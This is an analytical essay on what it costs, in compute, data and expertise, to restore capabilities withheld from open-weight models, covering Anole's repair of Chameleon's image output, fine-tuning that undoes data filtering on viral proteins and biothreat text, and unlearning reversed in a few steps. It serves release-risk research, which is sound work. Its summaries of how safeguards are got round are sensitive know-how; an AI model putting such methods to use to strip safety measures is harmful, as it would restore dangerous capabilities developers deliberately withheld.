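# Measuring the cost of restoring a capability withheld from an open-weight model: compute, data and expertise

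## What it means to restore a withheld capability, and what it costs

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download, run and modify. Once the files are public, the developer cannot recall them. Some developers publish a model's weights but hold back part of the system so that the released version cannot do something the full system can. Others sometimes rebuild the missing ability and report the resources they used.

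Meta's Chameleon is a well-documented case of a withheld capability. The full system could both read and generate images along with text. On 18 June 2024, Meta released versions with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters that accepted text and images but produced only text (Meta, 2024). Meta wrote that risks remained and that it was not releasing the image generation model for the time being.

By the end of July, four researchers in Shanghai had published Anole, a version of the smaller Chameleon that can generate images. Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) reported in *ANOLE* that they had trained on 5,859 images and adjusted fewer than 40 million parameters. The run took about 30 minutes on eight A100s, a type of data-centre graphics processor. This is about 4 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one processor used for one hour, and would cost about $8 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

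A team at Peking University followed in September, according to the upload history of PKU-Alignment's *AA-chameleon-7b-base* (2024). *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team wanted a Chameleon with image output for its own experiments and made one because Meta had not published one. Align-Anything's documentation, *Chameleon Plus Fine-Tuning Pipeline*, puts the training set at about 4,600 images, from the same kind of art collection the Anole group had used.

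On these numbers, withholding image generation delayed its restoration by a few weeks, and restoring it cost a few dollars. The numbers are probably accurate, but they may not capture everything the restoration took. That depends on how Chameleon works and on what else went into the two projects.

### Why so little training was enough

Chameleon processes images and text as a single sequence of tokens. An encoder converts a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 tokens, each from a fixed codebook of 8,192 visual codes. The main body of the model, a transformer, predicts the next token in the sequence, and its last layer, the output layer, scores every possible next token. A decoder then converts the chosen image tokens back into pixels.

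In *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models* (2025), members of the Anole group (Hu, Ma and colleagues) described how they had located the fault. The released Chameleon could describe pictures well, which suggested that its encoder and transformer were in order. In the output layer, however, they found that the numbers belonging to image tokens were abnormal, as if someone had added noise to them. So they froze everything else and fine-tuned that block, meaning they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. The block's size explains the parameter count, since 8,192 codes times 4,096 numbers per code (the usual width for a model of this size) is about 34 million.

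Meta had already done the rest of the training. It had trained the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon on 3.5 billion images, according to a comparison in *Transfusion* (2024), a paper on a different design for combining text and images. Anole's training set is about 600,000 times smaller. The 4 GPU-hours went to reconnecting an ability that the released transformer still contained. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues repaired the output layer using only four photographs of faces, and the resulting model could draw camels, wine glasses, dogs and valleys, which it could not have learned to draw from those photographs.

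### What the reported figures leave out

The four GPU-hours cover only one successful run, which took 30 minutes. Before settling on the output layer, the group had to test the released model and form a hypothesis about what was wrong with it. They also tried fine-tuning all the parameters with the same settings, but that model produced only stripes. The 30 minutes do not include the tests, the striped run or the time spent selecting the images, which the group says it chose carefully.

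Chern and colleagues relied partly on other people's work. They thank Meta for the code behind most of their image-producing software, and they credit the contributors to a proposed change in Transformers, a widely used open-source library, as crucial to their training code. A restorer who had to write all of this alone would have had more work to do, which a count of GPUs would not include.

No one published staff hours either. Four authors working forty-hour weeks from Meta's release to the end of July would have put in about 960 hours. The true number may well be much lower, but the labor very likely still cost more than eight dollars.

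The most important omission is arguably the level of performance. The first Anole paper contains sample pictures and comments on them but no benchmark score, so a reader cannot tell how much of Chameleon's drawing ability came back. Later work by the same group suggests that much of it was still missing. Adding 30,000 images brought no noticeable improvement. After the group added 100,000 more from a set of high-quality synthetic pictures, the model still had trouble following instructions. When asked for a person holding a guitar, for example, it left out the guitar. The group's explanation is that training the output layer can bring out what the transformer already contains but can hardly add to it.

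Hu and colleagues went back to fine-tuning all the parameters, this time with a different training objective. The resulting model eventually passed 0.39 on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a generated picture depicts what the prompt asked for. The unreleased Chameleon of the same size scored 0.39, so the two are comparable on this benchmark, as Hu and colleagues say. But they don't report how many GPU-hours the fine-tuning that reached this score took. The 4 GPU-hours were for a different model, so they don't show that Chameleon's image generation can be fully restored with that much compute.

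Align-Anything's documentation is less complete. It gives no hardware or run time, and it describes the training data as a subset of 4,600 images in one place and as the full collection in another. It does report a comparison with Anole on 500 tasks that mix text and pictures, judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which Align-Anything's model had 240 wins, 175 losses and 85 ties. But the team had trained that model further on its own mixed text-and-image data, so the result is not evidence that training on 4,600 images works as well as training on 5,859.

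Meta released Chameleon for research only, and Anole's weights carry the same licence. A company that wanted to sell the restored model would therefore have to consider a legal cost that two university groups could leave out.

### Three ways to withhold a capability

Restoring Chameleon's missing ability took few resources, partly because of how Meta had withheld it. Developers can withhold a capability in at least three ways, and each requires the person restoring it to supply something different.

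*Omitting a component.* The developer trains the full system and publishes it without one part, such as an encoder or an output layer. I include Chameleon here because the image rows of its output layer were in the file but useless, which for a restorer is much the same as missing. The released weights still contain the knowledge, but the restorer has to rebuild the connection to it. This takes paired data, meaning examples that give both an input and the output the missing part should produce for it.

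A developer can filter the training data before training begins, removing material such as texts on a dangerous technique so that the model never learns from it. The model may then have little relevant ability to reconnect, and whoever restores the capability has to supply the knowledge. If Meta had kept all pictures out of Chameleon's training, the 5,859 images used to restore its image generation would almost certainly have achieved very little.

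*Training a behaviour away.* The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests or avoid certain outputs. Much of the underlying ability tends to stay in the weights. Restoring the behaviour requires examples of it, which are often easy to collect or write.

A single release can combine these kinds of withholding. Meta both safety-tuned the public Chameleon models and disabled their image output. The cost of reversing one kind is weak evidence about the cost of reversing another, and Anole's figure is for restoring a component when all the components around it were intact.

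### A definition of restoration cost

Restoration cost is everything a restorer spends to bring the released model up to a stated level. Call that level q, the recovery threshold. It is a score on some test, often the score of a model from which nobody withheld anything. Three inputs go into the work: compute C, data D and hours of skilled labour H. With their prices, the definition is

$$R(q) = \min \left( p_C \cdot C + p_D \cdot D + w \cdot H \right)$$

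where p_C is the price of a unit of compute (a GPU-hour, or an arithmetic operation once someone has converted operations to dollars), p_D is the price of an example and w is the hourly wage. The minimum runs over every combination of C, D and H that gets the model to q. There are many such combinations, since the inputs partly replace one another. A good engineer may find a method that needs fewer examples, and extra compute can sometimes generate examples that nobody has to collect. Failed attempts count towards all three inputs.

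For Anole, the first term, compute, is eight dollars. If the work took 100 hours at 50 dollars an hour (both figures are illustrative guesses), the third term would be 5,000 dollars, about 600 times as much. Halving the price of compute would then change the total by less than 0.1%.

Because R(q) is a minimum, a full account of what one team spent gives an upper limit on it. Someone else might need less, as the four-face experiment suggests for a very modest q. An account of the final run alone gives no such limit, since the terms it leaves out could be any size.

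The cost also depends on q, and it can rise steeply. *Lumina-mGPT* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) started from the same released Chameleon weights and aimed for photorealistic images in many shapes and sizes. It used 10 million image-text pairs and 32 A100s for seven days (5,376 GPU-hours), and scored 0.56 on GenEval. That is more than 1,300 times Anole's compute. Some of that compute went toward things Meta's own model never had, such as higher resolution, so the total is not strictly a cost of restoration. But both projects could be described as "giving Chameleon image generation", so a cost reported without a threshold could refer to either.

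The formula is most useful when one of the inputs it prices is not for sale. Suppose a developer releases a speech model without its voice encoder, which turns a recording of a speaker into a list of numbers representing the voice, called a voice embedding. To train a replacement, a restorer would want recordings paired with the original encoder's embeddings. If the training again takes 4 GPU-hours, a team that already has such pairs will truthfully report a cost of eight dollars. But if only the developer can produce the pairs and will not sell them, a team without them faces a p_D that is in effect infinite. It must find a method that does not need the pairs, or it cannot reach q at any price. The first team's figure is no use to this team, and cheaper processors would not help because the obstacle is missing data.

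Restoring image generation to Chameleon did not raise this problem, because paired data was easy to produce. The public version still accepted images as input, so it included a working image encoder, which could convert any captioned image into the tokens the output layer had to learn to produce.

Skilled labour can run short in a similar way. Paying for more hours helps little if the people available lack the relevant tacit knowledge, meaning skill that comes from practice or personal contact and that written instructions do not fully convey. If only a few dozen people could have looked at Chameleon's output layer and recognised what was wrong, the wage w would not be a market price in any ordinary sense. The number was probably far larger, but no one has measured it.

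### First-time cost and repeat cost

R(q) also changes once somebody has restored the capability. First-time cost is what the first successful restorer spends, including the search for a method that works. Repeat cost is what a later restorer spends once the method, data or restored weights are public.

The Anole group published all three, so anyone who wanted a version of Chameleon that generates images could then download one. The Hugging Face page for a repackaged copy, *Anole 7b v0.1 hf*, shows 2,026 downloads in a month. For those users, C, D and H were all close to zero, at least at Anole's level of quality. Higher quality still required further training. *Thinking with Generated Images* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used Anole as its base model and first trained it further on a large image set. Even after that training, the model scored only 0.38 out of 1 on GenEval prompts that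 ask for two objects.

Align-Anything's restoration falls somewhere between the two. The team did its own training, but it trained the same output layer as Anole, two months after the Anole paper had named the part that needed repair, and its paper cites Anole. The restoration is good evidence that the method works for another team. It is much weaker evidence of what finding the method would have taken that team, so the two projects shouldn't be counted as independent measurements of first-time cost.

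A developer deciding whether to withhold a capability needs to know both the first-time cost and the repeat cost of restoring it. The first-time cost affects whether and how soon a restored version will appear, and the repeat cost affects how many people will have it afterwards. The repeat cost can drop to almost nothing in a day if someone publishes the restored weights, which, like the original weights, nobody can recall.

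### Four views of what to count

People who agree on all of this can still take four main positions on which number should be the headline figure. One is to count compute, which is easy to measure and compare across projects; Anole used 4 GPU-hours. Another is to count data, because examples are often the input a restorer cannot get; Anole used 5,859 captioned pictures, which were easy to get. A third is to count expertise, and for Anole the relevant fact is that four specialists knew where to look. The last is to count the whole project, including the striped images, the extra 130,000 pictures that hardly helped and the borrowed code. By that measure, nobody yet knows what restoring Chameleon took.

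## The case for counting compute

The argument for counting compute starts from a claim by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards on any model. A developer who publishes weights, they write, can therefore only hope to make this onerous. If they are right, someone can nearly always restore a withheld capability, and what matters is how much effort that takes. Comparing that effort across models, methods and years requires a unit that means the same thing in all of them.

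Arithmetic operations are the closest thing to a common unit for measuring restoration effort. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication, and restoration runs are large enough that people count them in exaFLOPs, or 10^18 operations. Anyone can estimate the count from a model's size and the amount of data it processed, which most papers report. The count doesn't depend on whose processors did the work, so when rental prices fall or a faster chip comes out, only the price needs updating. Staff hours lack these advantages because hardly anyone publishes them, and the difficulty of finding data has no agreed unit.

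GPU-hours are harder to compare across different hardware. Anole restored Chameleon's image output in 4 GPU-hours on A100s, which have a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. The newer H100 has a peak of 989 trillion, so at the same fraction of peak speed the same job would take about 1.3 GPU-hours. If the A100s ran at about a third of their peak, the job took roughly 1.5 exaFLOPs, which can be compared with the figures below.

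### A restoration measured against a twin

Anole had no benchmark score, so its compute figure was the compute used to reach an unknown level of capability. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, avoided this problem by training the comparison model themselves.

The researchers worked with ESM-2, a family of models that learn to fill in hidden letters in protein sequences, much as a text model learns to predict words. Developers of biological models have tended to rely on data filtering as a safeguard, usually leaving out material about viruses. The researchers trained ESM-2 models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens (one token is one amino acid). At each size, they trained one model on the full data set and the others on versions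 with viral proteins removed.

Each wider filter removed everything the narrower ones did and more. The narrowest removed 0.11% of the sequences and the widest 4.8%, including non-viral proteins closely related to viral ones. At 3 billion parameters, the group trained only the unfiltered model and the two with the widest filters.

Filtering worked as intended. Removing all viral proteins from the training data raised prediction error on them by 0.006 nats (a standard unit for such errors) at 8 million parameters and by 0.173 nats at 3 billion. Error on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any size.

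Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences they had withheld. They counted a model as recovered the first time it scored at least as well as the unfiltered model of the same size, which had trained on all the data. This gives a clear recovery threshold because nobody has to choose a target score. They applied it to two abilities, language modelling and mutation scoring. Language modelling here means predicting hidden letters in proteins that none of the models had trained on. For mutation scoring, the model ranks mutations by their likely effect, and the researchers compare the ranking with laboratory measurements.

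They usually scored the models every 500 steps, so the compute a model needed to recover is known only as an interval, between the last checkpoint where it hadn't recovered and the first where it had. The table shows these intervals for the widest filter. The exaFLOP figures are the group's, and the token and dollar figures follow from its stated assumptions.

| Parameters | Language modelling (exaFLOPs) | Tokens (billions) | Cost (USD) | Mutation scoring (exaFLOPs) | Cost (USD) |
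|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8M and 35M | under 0.04 | under 0.13 | under 0.15 | under 0.15 | under 0.50 |
| 150M | 0.29–0.44 | 0.26–0.39 | 1.0–1.5 | under 0.15 | under 0.50 |
| 650M | 4.1–4.6 | 0.92–1.05 | 14–15 | 0.6–1.2 | 2–4 |
| 3B | 14–24 | 0.79–1.31 | 47–79 | 4.8–7.1 | 16–23 |

Even with a twin model to compare against, the compute needed to restore a capability depends on which task and which test proteins are used. At 3 billion parameters, restoring mutation scoring took about a third of the compute that restoring language modelling did. The language-modelling figure is for one group of 1,462 test proteins. At 650 million parameters, some other groups matched the twin within 0.6 exaFLOPs, roughly a seventh of the compute this group needed.

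The averages also obscure shortfalls that remained on a few of the 45 sets of laboratory measurements after all 5,000 steps. The largest was 0.136, on a correlation scale from −1 to 1. But the recovered 3-billion-parameter model seems to match its twin more than superficially. When the group trained both further on the same labelled data, their results on viral proteins were within 0.001 of each other.

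At 650 million parameters, error on non-viral proteins had also risen by 0.011 to 0.026 nats by the time the viral scores recovered. An exaFLOP figure doesn't measure this side effect. The increase is small compared with the gap of roughly 0.4 nats that the fine-tuning closed, but it's more damage than the filtering had done.

### From operations to dollars

The largest figure in the table is easy to check by hand. A common approximation for the compute C of a training run is

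$$C \approx 6 N D$$

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training works out how to adjust it. The fine-tuning run had 5,000 steps of 262,144 tokens, or 1.31 billion tokens. For 3 billion parameters,

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.31 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.4 \times 10^{19}$$

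which is 24 exaFLOPs.

Maiwald and colleagues use the formula (6N + 12Lsd)D, which also counts the work a transformer does to compare tokens with one another. L is the number of layers, s the maximum sequence length and d the width of each layer. The extra term adds about 6% for this model, but the parameter count is a little under 3 billion, so the total is still about 24. This is a slight overestimate because most proteins are shorter than the maximum length the formula assumes.

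Turning operations into dollars takes the processor's peak speed F, the fraction of it that a real run achieves (the utilisation, u) and the hourly rental price p:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{3600 \, u F} \times p$$

The group assumed 34% utilisation, at which an H100 performs about 1.21 exaFLOPs in an hour. The 24 exaFLOPs used to restore the viral ability would therefore take about 20 hours on one H100 and cost about 79 dollars at 4 dollars an hour. By the same formula, pretraining the model took roughly 5,700 exaFLOPs, so restoring the ability took about 0.4% as much compute.

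The 79 dollars covers the whole run. The group scored the largest model just four times, so the results show only that it recovered the capability between steps 3,000 and 5,000. Stopping as soon as it recovered might have cost little more than 47 dollars.

### Why steps and tokens mislead

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported a safeguard that was unusually durable at the time. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on 24,453 scientific papers. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

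Maiwald and colleagues later priced a fine-tuning run of ten thousand steps at only about 50 dollars. *Deep Ignorance* puts its attacks at about 17 hours on two H200 processors, and Maiwald and colleagues took this to cover all four fine-tuning runs in the experiment. A run that adjusts every parameter would then take close to 10 processor-hours, at 5 dollars per processor-hour.

However, the original wording could also mean 17 hours for each run, which would make the price about 170 dollars. An operation count helps to settle which reading is right. Six times 6.9 billion parameters times 305 million tokens is about 12.6 exaFLOPs. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so at 34% utilisation the run should take a little over 10 hours. A run of 34 processor-hours would imply utilisation of about 10%, which is poor for such a standard job. The 50-dollar reading is therefore very likely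 right, and nobody could have checked it from the number of steps.

The experimenter chooses how much data the model processes in each step before it is updated. A step was at most 32,768 tokens in *Deep Ignorance* and eight times that in the protein experiments, so the 10,000 steps on the language model covered less than a quarter of the tokens in the 5,000 steps on the protein model. Counting steps makes the language model look twice as hard to restore, even though its steps took about half the compute in total.

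The same thing happens on a smaller scale in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tested several ways of keeping biology out of it. One was RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal representation of a topic. Fine-tuning undid RMU in 50 steps, using 13 million tokens of biology text. Undoing strict data filtering took 350 steps and 92 million tokens, as did undoing the group's own method, which confines the unwanted knowledge to one part of the network and then deletes that part.

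A sevenfold difference in robustness is useful for deciding which method to develop further. Half of the fine-tuning text was about other subjects, so the totals were about 26 million and 182 million tokens. But with the conversion above, the cost of undoing the safeguard rises from about 13 cents to about 92 cents, and neither amount would deter anyone.

Discussing their own result, O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more, and that the extra steps cost very little.

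The 50 dollars is the price of the longest attack the group ran. O'Brien and colleagues say the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, while Maiwald and colleagues say recovery takes 10,000 steps. If the filtered models had not caught up with the unfiltered one by the end, 50 dollars is too low for full recovery by that method. It could also be too high for a better method, and later work has challenged the result by changing the parameterisation of the fine-tuning.

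### How exact the count is

Operation counts also vary somewhat with the training software. O'Brien and colleagues measured about 8.3 operations per parameter per token in their pretraining runs, rather than the usual estimate of 6. Their software saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which increased the total by 39%.

They also reported 56% utilisation, compared with the 34% assumed for the protein models, but most of the gap arises because the 56% includes the repeated arithmetic. Calculated with the usual factor of 6, utilisation is about 41%, which fits the 38 to 43% that Meta's engineers measured when training Llama 3. At 41% utilisation, the 79-dollar run would cost about 66 dollars. Combining the 56% with the standard formula would give 48 dollars, which is too low.

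So a dollar figure derived this way could easily be off by a third, and by more if the rental price is a guess. I don't think this is a serious problem for people who want to count compute, because the costs in the table range from a few cents to 79 dollars, and an error of a third barely affects comparisons across that range. But a restorer should publish the operation count and the formula behind it, and treat the dollar figure as an approximate conversion.

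### Measuring the gap in compute

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used compute for a different purpose, to express how much a filtered model lacks. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text from which they had filtered medical content. For some models they removed whole documents, and for others only the individual tokens that a classifier had marked as medical.

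Their measure is loss-matched compute. Suppose a filtered model took compute C_f to train and ends up with a certain loss (average prediction error) on medical text. The unfiltered models trace out a curve of loss against compute, which is close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. From that curve one can read off C_b, the compute at which an unfiltered model would have had the same medical loss. The slowdown is then

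$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

For the largest models, removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30. Removing tokens gave more than 7,000.

Training a 1.8-billion-parameter model on the usual 20 tokens per parameter takes about 400 exaFLOPs, which costs about 1,300 dollars at the H100 prices above. A slowdown of 7,000 means the model predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model that cost 19 cents to train. The exact slowdown is uncertain because, by the same arithmetic, the unfiltered models span a factor of only about 900 in compute, so the estimate appears to rely on extending the curve well below the smallest of them.

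Shilov and colleagues had already used a similar conversion to describe collateral damage. Their method made the model slightly worse at general knowledge, by about as much as training it with 5% less compute would have.

Loss-matched compute is a good way to compare filters, but it is easy to mistake for the compute needed to restore a capability. It measures how far behind the filtered model is, and the amount of fine-tuning needed to catch up can be quite different. Rathi and Radford also measured the fine-tuning, training each model on medical text until it matched the unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model filtered by token needed about 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU, and the model filtered by document needed about 1.5 times as many. Token filtering therefore took about 9 times as many tokens to undo as document filtering, whereas their loss-matched compute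 slowdowns differ by a factor of more than 200.

The RMU results show that a model's loss before fine-tuning can be a poor guide to the compute needed to restore a capability. The RMU model started with the highest loss on medical text in the experiment, about three times that of the model filtered by token, yet it took the least compute to restore. Most of that loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, presumably because the knowledge was still in the weights.

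### Whether larger models cost more to restore

If restoration gets harder as models grow, then a restoration cost of 79 dollars for a 3-billion-parameter model could be reassuring about much larger ones. Two studies seem to disagree on whether it does. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their pretraining data to recover. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share rises with size, and they point out the conflict.

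Much of the conflict comes from dividing by different amounts of pretraining. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data in proportion to their size, so their largest model saw about 30 times as many tokens as their smallest. The share needed for recovery could therefore be 30 times smaller for the largest model even if the number of tokens needed were the same. The protein models all saw 315 billion tokens, so for them a larger share means more tokens. Both findings could reflect the same underlying pattern.

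Counting operations makes this clearer, because each token takes more of them in a larger model. For the total compute to fall with size in Rathi and Radford's experiments, the share would have to shrink by a factor of nearly 900 between their smallest and largest models. It seems much more likely that the total compute needed for restoration rose with model size in both sets of experiments.

There may still be a real disagreement. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens, and found that larger models do improve faster with each step of fine-tuning. But filtering also leaves larger models further behind their unfiltered twins, and this wider gap outweighed the faster learning.

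The evidence for their version is weaker at the top of the range than in the middle. On language modelling, the 650-million-parameter model needed 0.92 to 1.05 billion tokens and the 3-billion-parameter model needed 0.79 to 1.31 billion. These intervals overlap, so the larger model may have needed no more tokens than the smaller one. The compute intervals don't overlap, mainly because each token takes about four times as much compute at the larger size. The mutation scoring results fit the claim better, since the smaller model needed 0.13 to 0.26 billion tokens and the larger needed 0.26 to 0.39 billion. The group also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

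Suppose a model had 300 billion parameters, a hundred times as many as the largest protein model. If it needed the same 1.31 billion tokens to recover, the compute would cost about 7,900 dollars, which many people could afford. If the number of tokens had to grow in proportion to the parameters, it would cost about 790,000 dollars. Maiwald and colleagues say that the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. On present evidence I think it could, but their data don't show which of the two cases holds, and extrapolating by a factor of a hundred is unreliable in any case.

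### Where more compute did not help

All of these figures assume that the restorer already has the right data. Maiwald and colleagues state that they exclude the cost of finding and curating suitable sequences. They consider this reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant data is public, but warn that it may not be elsewhere.

They also ran an experiment that shows how much the assumption matters. They took the 3-billion-parameter model with the widest filter and fine-tuned it for 3,000 steps on labelled laboratory measurements, none of which involved viral proteins. A developer who filters out viral data would have no reason to withhold these measurements. The model's average mutation score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered twin. Including some viral measurements in the training mixture closed 82% of the gap. On a second,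 more independent set of measurements, fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap without viral measurements and 51% with them.

These numbers overstate the restoration somewhat, because the twin in that comparison had no extra training. When the group trained the twin on the same non-viral measurements, the twin improved too, and the gap between the two models shrank only from 0.116 to 0.091. Some of the filtered model's gain was general skill at the task. The filtered model did not reach the twin's original score within the 3,000 steps, so the restoration failed under the parity rule, and the compute it would require is unknown.

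O'Brien and colleagues got a starker result with text. They repeated their fine-tuning with the same settings, but used Wikipedia articles instead of the papers on biological threats. This took a similar amount of compute, but the filtered models' scores on the withheld subject did not improve.

Training on the same Wikipedia articles quickly broke the safeguards the group had added after pretraining. When a developer has only suppressed an ability, almost any further training may bring it back, and in that case restoring it takes little besides compute.

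O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good data will become the main bottleneck for filtered models. They had the advantage of a collection that other researchers had already built. Those researchers reported spending more than $200,000 on their data sets and accompanying tests, while the fine-tuning run that used the data cost about $50.

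## The case for counting data

An estimate in GPU-hours applies only if the restorer already has the right training examples, as was the case for the $50 fine-tuning run on the *Deep Ignorance* models. People who favor counting data argue that almost anyone can rent a GPU for a day, but the examples may belong to someone who won't share them or may not exist yet.

### What an example costs

Examples come from roughly six kinds of source, and each needs its own unit of cost.

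| Source | Unit of cost | What can put the data out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public and ready to use | Download and storage, usually close to nothing | The host takes it down |
| Public but needing curation | Hours of work per usable example | Nobody recorded the link between input and output |
| Bought or licensed | Price per pair or per licence | The owner refuses to sell, or forbids this use |
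| Labelled by people | Labelling hours per example, times the wage | Too few people can tell the right answer |
| Measured in a laboratory | Price per measurement, and weeks until results | The work needs restricted materials or a special facility |
| Under access control | Waiting time and the chance of approval | A committee says no, or the data may not leave its server |

The earlier definition of restoration cost used a single price per example, p_D. A more detailed version of the data term is

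$$\text{data cost} = F + \frac{D}{y}\,(a + h w)$$

where F is a fixed cost such as a licence, D is the number of usable examples, y is the share of collected examples that turn out to be usable, a is the fee for each one collected, h is the hours someone spends on it and w is the hourly wage. Waiting time needs a separate entry, since money often can't shorten it.

For well-organized public data, such as protein sequences, every term is close to zero. But a blog post on a National Academies report, *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), notes that well-curated biological data sets are scarce outside a few areas like protein sequences and structures. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) describes American biological data as highly siloed and hard to combine. With data like that, h can be large and y small even though a is zero.

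Labelling is the easiest to price. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) gives a range of about $1 to $50 an hour for annotation work. If the Anole group had needed people to caption its 5,859 images at three minutes each, the work would have taken about 293 hours and cost between $293 and $14,650, compared with $8 for the run's compute.

Kandpal and Raffel also price whole data sets by their replacement cost, or what it would cost to pay people to write the same amount of text again. They assume that people type 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate a 5,000-word academic paper costs $11, so the 24,453 papers used in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $269,000, more than 5,000 times the price of the fine-tuning run. Even this estimate is far too low, because it covers only typing.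 The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 by the same method, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, not counting printing.

For 64 language models, Kandpal and Raffel estimate that replacing the training data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. However, they are arguing about what developers ought to pay writers, and they note that developers have mostly collected the text for almost nothing. A restorer can do the same with any text that is still online, so the replacement cost matters only when no copy is available.

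Licensing is harder to price in advance. Publishers and social media companies have sold data to AI developers, but a company that sells to one buyer can refuse the next. The voice encoder described earlier is the extreme case, because only the developer could produce the pairs.

Data under access control may be free but take a long time to obtain. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, say that the committees controlling human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to consider a request, and that researchers find it difficult or impossible to appeal. Someone with a deadline may have to do without a data set even though it is free.

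### How many examples a model needs

The number of examples, D, matters as much as their price, and it depends on how much the model has already learned from other data. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) measured this dependence by withholding single skills from models and then giving the training data back. Its most detailed experiments used chess models trained to predict the next move in records of online games, with one token per move. The withheld skill was responding to check, which comes up in about 7% of positions.

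Training normally compares the model's prediction with the move actually played (the target) and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In target thinning, the researchers drop this comparison for some or all of the in-check positions. The moves stay in the record, so the model's input still shows how players got out of check, but the model isn't trained to predict those moves.

A model that has trained for longer is better at chess in general, which would confound any comparison. Marosi and Antal therefore compared models with the same background loss, which is the average prediction error on positions that were not withheld.

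Then they returned the targets. They took saved copies of models that had never trained on in-check targets, switched those targets back on, and continued training on new games until the model put 60% of its probability on legal moves when in check. The acquisition cost is

$$A = \frac{T_{\text{return}}}{T_{\text{init}}}$$

where T_return is the number of tokens this took and T_init is the number a model of the same size needs to reach the same score from initialization, when its weights are still random.

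Starting from the most advanced copy in each training run, the model needed at most 0.10 to 0.78% of the tokens required to learn the capability from initialization, depending on the run. A model with 9.7 million parameters, for example, needed about 118 million tokens from initialization but only about 0.93 million from the advanced copy. Since about 7% of positions were relevant, it needed roughly 66,000 relevant examples instead of 8.4 million.

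Less advanced copies of the same model needed far more. A copy that had trained on 77 million tokens needed 24%, one at 145 million needed 11%, and one at 619 million needed 0.8%. So a model can do without most of the specific data, but only after it has made enough general progress on other data.

### How the warm-up changes the figure

These percentages leave out 50 training steps. The saved copies contained the model's weights but not the state of the optimizer, the part of the training software that keeps running averages to decide how far to adjust each weight. Before switching the in-check targets back on, Marosi and Antal spent 20 steps re-estimating those averages and another 30 gradually raising the learning rate (the size of the adjustments).

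Each step processes 131,072 tokens, so the warm-up used about 6.6 million tokens, seven times as many as the 9.7-million-parameter model then needed to learn the skill. Counting the warm-up tokens raises that model's acquisition cost from about 0.8% to 6.3%. For a 64-million-parameter model, it rises from about 0.25% to 6.2%, a factor of 25. Across all the chess runs, the range rises from 0.10–0.78% to 3.1–7.5%.

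Both ranges are correct, and the choice between them depends on which input is scarce. The warm-up steps used no withheld targets, so someone short of examples should use the lower range. Someone paying for processors should use the higher one, because the processors also run during the warm-up.

Even the lower range probably overstates the data required. The 64-million-parameter model learned the skill in about two steps, which is too few to measure precisely. With a quarter as many tokens in each step, it needed about 111,000 tokens instead of 275,000.

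In some experiments on molecules written as strings of characters, models regained the target scores during a 20-step warm-up. When the model was well advanced, it reached the target score within 14 to 20 steps, whatever its size. That step count may reflect the warm-up schedule more than the amount of data the skill requires.

### A control for learning in general

A network that has trained on millions of chess moves might quickly learn any new rule about chess positions, even a meaningless one. Marosi and Antal tested this with a permuted rule, which they made by shuffling the move labels by one fixed scheme so that the target at each in-check position became a different move that didn't follow from the position in the usual way. The permuted rule is as predictable as the real one, and a network trained from initialization took the same number of tokens to learn either, to within 6%. A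 partly trained model took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the permuted rule as the real one.

For the most advanced copy of the 9.7-million-parameter model, the ratio was about 13. That copy learned the permuted rule with only around a tenth of the tokens needed from initialization. So of the full saving of more than a hundredfold, about tenfold came from starting with a network already trained on chess, and the further factor of 13 came from what the model had learned about the real rule from other positions.

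Counting all 50 warm-up steps for both rules lowers the ratio from 13 to about 2.5, and a reader could easily conclude that the model had learned little about check beforehand.

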